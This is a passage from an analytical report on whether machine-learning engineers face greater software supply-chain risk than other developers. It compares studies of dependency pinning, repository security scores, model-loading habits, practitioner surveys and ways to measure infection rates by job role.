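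Testing the first claim requires a count of attempted attacks per person for machine-learning engineers and for other developers. The second requires the share of attempts that succeed against each group when both face the same attack. The third requires a list of what an intruder could read or log in to from a typical machine in each group. No published study seems to have made any of these comparisons, so the available evidence is indirect.

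### Whether intruders attack them more often

Some intruders choose people who work with models, as the fake OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen repositories show. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) also describes the torchtriton package of 2022 as a targeted attack on a major research package. The targeting is less certain in that case, because whoever registered the name may have been looking for any popular project with an unclaimed dependency.

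Examples like these can't establish how often machine-learning developers are targeted. If one developer in twenty works in machine learning and one attack in twenty uses machine-learning bait, those developers are targeted only in proportion to their numbers. Nobody knows the real proportions, and news reports are a poor guide to them because a fake OpenAI repository is more newsworthy than a fake date library.

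The largest campaigns of 2026 mostly took whatever credentials they found, and even at OpenAI the malware came in through a web library, not a machine-learning tool. TeamPCP did reach LiteLLM in March, but it got in through Trivy, a scanner used by all kinds of projects, so the group may not have set out to attack an AI library.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found no factor that predicted which organisations had faced attacks. But the survey covered attacks on machine-learning systems, not laptops, and had no comparison group of other developers.

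The claim that intruders attack machine-learning engineers more often than other developers is unproven. It may be becoming truer, since the intruders at LiteLLM and Railway in October looked for keys to AI models. But many web developers now have such keys too, so anyone who builds on a model is a target for these intruders.

### Routes that other developers seldom meet

The best argument from working habits that machine-learning engineers are more exposed is that they run outside code in more ways. Like other developers, they install packages and editor extensions, but they also load pickle files and run custom model code, which web developers rarely do. In March 2025, 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files. ModelShield found little real malware, however, which suggests that intruders have so far made little use of these extra routes.

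Research code is a more ordinary route, and machine-learning engineers probably use it much more than web developers do. It also often fails, which leads to extra installs. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested 19 notebooks and fully reproduced only two. Most of the failures came from missing data, but four came from packages that wouldn't import or didn't work together. An engineer who gets an error like that installs other versions until something works.

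Research repositories also score lower than professional projects on Scorecard, an automated tool that rates a repository's security practices from 0 to 10. Hegewald and Beyer found an average of 3.5 across 3,248 research repositories. An earlier study found averages of 4.79 for projects on PyPI and 4.82 for those on npm, but it used an older version of the tool that was more lenient on some checks.

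Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, made a fairer comparison by running the tool on both groups themselves. The median score was 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories and 3.9 for 2,575 repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. But research projects run by a community or foundation scored 3.6, while those run by one person scored 2.7. Most of the gap seems to come from who maintains the code, so a web library with a single maintainer might well score badly too.

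These scores cover research software from every discipline, and they describe the people who publish code, not the engineers who download it. A low score means an intruder could more easily change a repository before an engineer clones it. In research projects' favour, Hegewald and Beyer found that 98.7% of the repositories had no dangerous automated workflow, the kind of weakness that let an outsider into TanStack.

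### Pinned versions in machine-learning repositories

In *Computational Reproducibility*, Blum and Schenkel report the largest measurement of dependency habits in machine learning. Of 151,759 GitHub repositories linked to machine-learning papers, as they stood in December 2024, only 46.6% had any file that might help someone rebuild the original environment. Excluding repositories that contain no Python would raise the share to at most 54%.

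The table shows how completely the files for pip and conda specified package versions.

| | pip files | Conda files |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 82,225 | 11,523 |
| Version given for every package | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Version given for some packages | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| No versions given | 18.4% | 2.8% |
| Invalid, empty or no packages listed | 6.9% | 2.6% |

Blum and Schenkel were studying whether the research could be reproduced, so their categories fit security imperfectly. They appear to count setting a minimum version as specifying a version, although a minimum doesn't keep out a new malicious release. Also, 7.4% of the pip files install something directly from a GitHub repository or another web address.

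Researchers seem to pin packages to specific versions to keep their code working, with security as a side effect. In the pip files, 83% of the entries for PyTorch give a version, compared with 64% for tqdm, which draws progress bars. The wrong version of PyTorch can stop a program from running, while almost any version of tqdm will work. Blum and Schenkel were surprised that 98.5% of the entries for certifi, a list of trusted web certificates, gave a version, since old certificates are a security risk. The likely explanation is `pip freeze`, which lists installed packages with their versions, including packages the researcher has never heard of.

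The nearest baseline is *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the component lists that GitHub generates for projects. It found that in the average Python project, 80% of components had a version. The figures Blum and Schenkel give for the 25 most common packages in their pip files work out to 77%.

The difference is small, and the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since one is an average over projects and the other pools all the entries for 25 packages. GitHub's Python projects also include plenty of machine learning, which would hide some of any gap, and the 77% leaves out every repository with no pip file. Still, figures this close count against the claim that machine-learning engineers are much worse at pinning.

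Code published with papers may also be a poor guide to work inside companies. *Project smells* (2022) found that dependency management was better in its industrial setting than in open-source machine-learning projects, though practices varied a lot between developers. Some engineers there thought a manual workflow was fine for disciplined, experienced users but easy for others to misuse.

### Other developers' dependencies

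Web developers also depend on many packages. According to *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), the median JavaScript project on GitHub directly uses 11 packages in production, and those bring in 150 more. Including development tools, it has 848 indirect dependencies. In one respect, web developers have been easier to attack than machine-learning engineers, because npm has long run install scripts by default.

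AI coding tools are spreading the habit of leaving out package versions to all developers. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that language models asked for a `requirements.txt` file routinely list bare package names. GPT-5.4 was nearly 89 percentage points less likely to give versions there than inside the code. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that about a quarter of 1,063 coding-agent configurations with MCP connections to other tools had at least one package with no fixed version. A web developer who uses a coding agent can easily have both problems.

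Researchers have compared machine-learning projects with other software, but mainly on code quality. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (Agh, Cimendag and Wagner, 2026) cites a comparison of 1,048 data-science projects with 1,099 others. The data-science projects had more functions with too many inputs and variables, which makes code harder to read but doesn't give an intruder access. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) reports that machine-learning projects test less of their code. This matters a little for security, because failing tests helped to expose the TanStack attack.

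A team could use the same 2,147 projects to compare dependency files, counting exact versions, minimum versions and bare names separately. It would need to match projects by age and number of contributors, because otherwise it might compare students' work with professionals' work. Established machine-learning projects can look quite professional. Agh and colleagues studied 279 active projects with at least five contributors each and found automated building, testing or deployment in 87.5% of them.

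### What practitioners say about security

*Secure coding for web applications* (2025) cites an Open Source Security Foundation figure that 53% of all developers have had no training in secure programming. Risky habits in machine-learning work are commonly explained by this lack of training, since many machine-learning engineers trained as scientists. Web developers may also know little about security.

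Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) ran the survey most relevant to this question, reported in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they felt with short loading scripts, without telling them that the study was about security. When a script used PyTorch with weights-only loading turned off, 28 people (53%) worried that the file could run code, compared with 13 when it was turned on.

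The answers changed more for Keras, another library for building models, which has a setting called `safe_mode`. With the setting off, 44 people worried about code running, and with it on only eight did. The word "safe" probably accounted for much of the difference, but Digregorio and colleagues found ways to run code even with the setting on. Of the 53 people, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site such as Hugging Face, which scans files. These people cared about security, but many of them trusted labels. Some of the developers in Siddiq and colleagues' study similarly misunderstood what `trust_remote_code` permits.

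Interview studies give mixed evidence on whether machine-learning work is more exposed. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 of 15 interviewees mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one such as passwords, encryption or sandboxing. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), based on 16 interviews with people who build on existing models, mentions only one who recommended checking a model's loading scripts for malicious code and choosing safetensors. But the interviewers had asked about AI safety, so most people talked about harmful or biased output.

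That study's participants had a median of four years' experience in software engineering, about as much as they had in deep learning. This doesn't support the view that machine-learning engineers are scientists who are new to software. However, the study also surveyed 86 people, and it had screened out anyone with no software experience, so its sample would understate any such inexperience.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest of the surveys, with 12 professionals. It found that a background in security, but not one in machine learning, was associated with concern about attacks on models. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. Even so, the result for that work experience only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.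 The survey does not establish that machine-learning engineers don't care about security.

None of these studies questioned a matching group of other developers or watched what people did on their own machines, so the evidence doesn't show that machine-learning engineers are more careless with ordinary packages. Their habits still expose them somewhat more, because they have some extra ways to run a stranger's code and probably run more code that few people have checked.

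### Whether a successful attack reaches more

The third claim is the most convincing, but it applies only to some engineers. Some can read the weights of a leading model, and on a shared cluster their accounts may also give an intruder access to colleagues' checkpoints.

Most machine-learning engineers aren't in that position. Many adapt models that anyone can download, or train small ones that would interest few people outside their company. Other developers can have enormous reach, as the attacks on a GitHub employee and on Axios's lead maintainer showed. A web developer may also have the password to a database of customers' payments, which a criminal gang would find much easier to sell than a model.

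A company can check whether its machine-learning engineers are more exposed than its other developers by sampling employees in each role, listing the credentials on their machines and testing what each one opens. If 40 of its 50 model trainers can copy the best checkpoint, compared with two of its 500 web developers, the model trainers are more exposed. The company could remove that difference within weeks by changing who has access.

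### Infection rates by job role

The most useful missing figure is the infection rate for each job role within the same company. A difference in infection rates between an AI laboratory and a bank could come from their security teams, laptops or rules about what people may install, rather than from the work itself. Within one company, many of these factors are the same for everyone.

Even a large company would struggle to measure directly whether machine-learning engineers are more exposed than other developers, because infections are rare. Suppose other developers have a 1-in-500 chance of infection each year and machine-learning engineers have twice that. A company with 800 other developers and 200 machine-learning engineers should expect 1.6 infections a year in the first group and 0.8 in the second, far too few to distinguish a real difference from chance. A standard calculation suggests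 it would need about 12,000 person-years of records for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A security vendor that monitors laptops at hundreds of companies might have enough data, if it also knew each user's job.

A single company could count a more common event, a request for a package version that the public index later withdrew as malicious. If its engineers install packages through a private mirror, the logs record who made each request, even when the mirror blocked it. The company should calculate the rate both per person and per install. If machine-learning engineers install packages three times as often as web developers and each install is equally risky, they will make three times as many such requests per person, even if they are just as careful.

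The count should also separate operating systems, since some malware works on only one of them. A group that mostly uses Macs could look careful only because the malware didn't run on its machines. The logs also would not show pickle files, cloned repositories and custom model code, where machine-learning work differs most from other software work. To cover those, the company would need records of what ran on the laptops.
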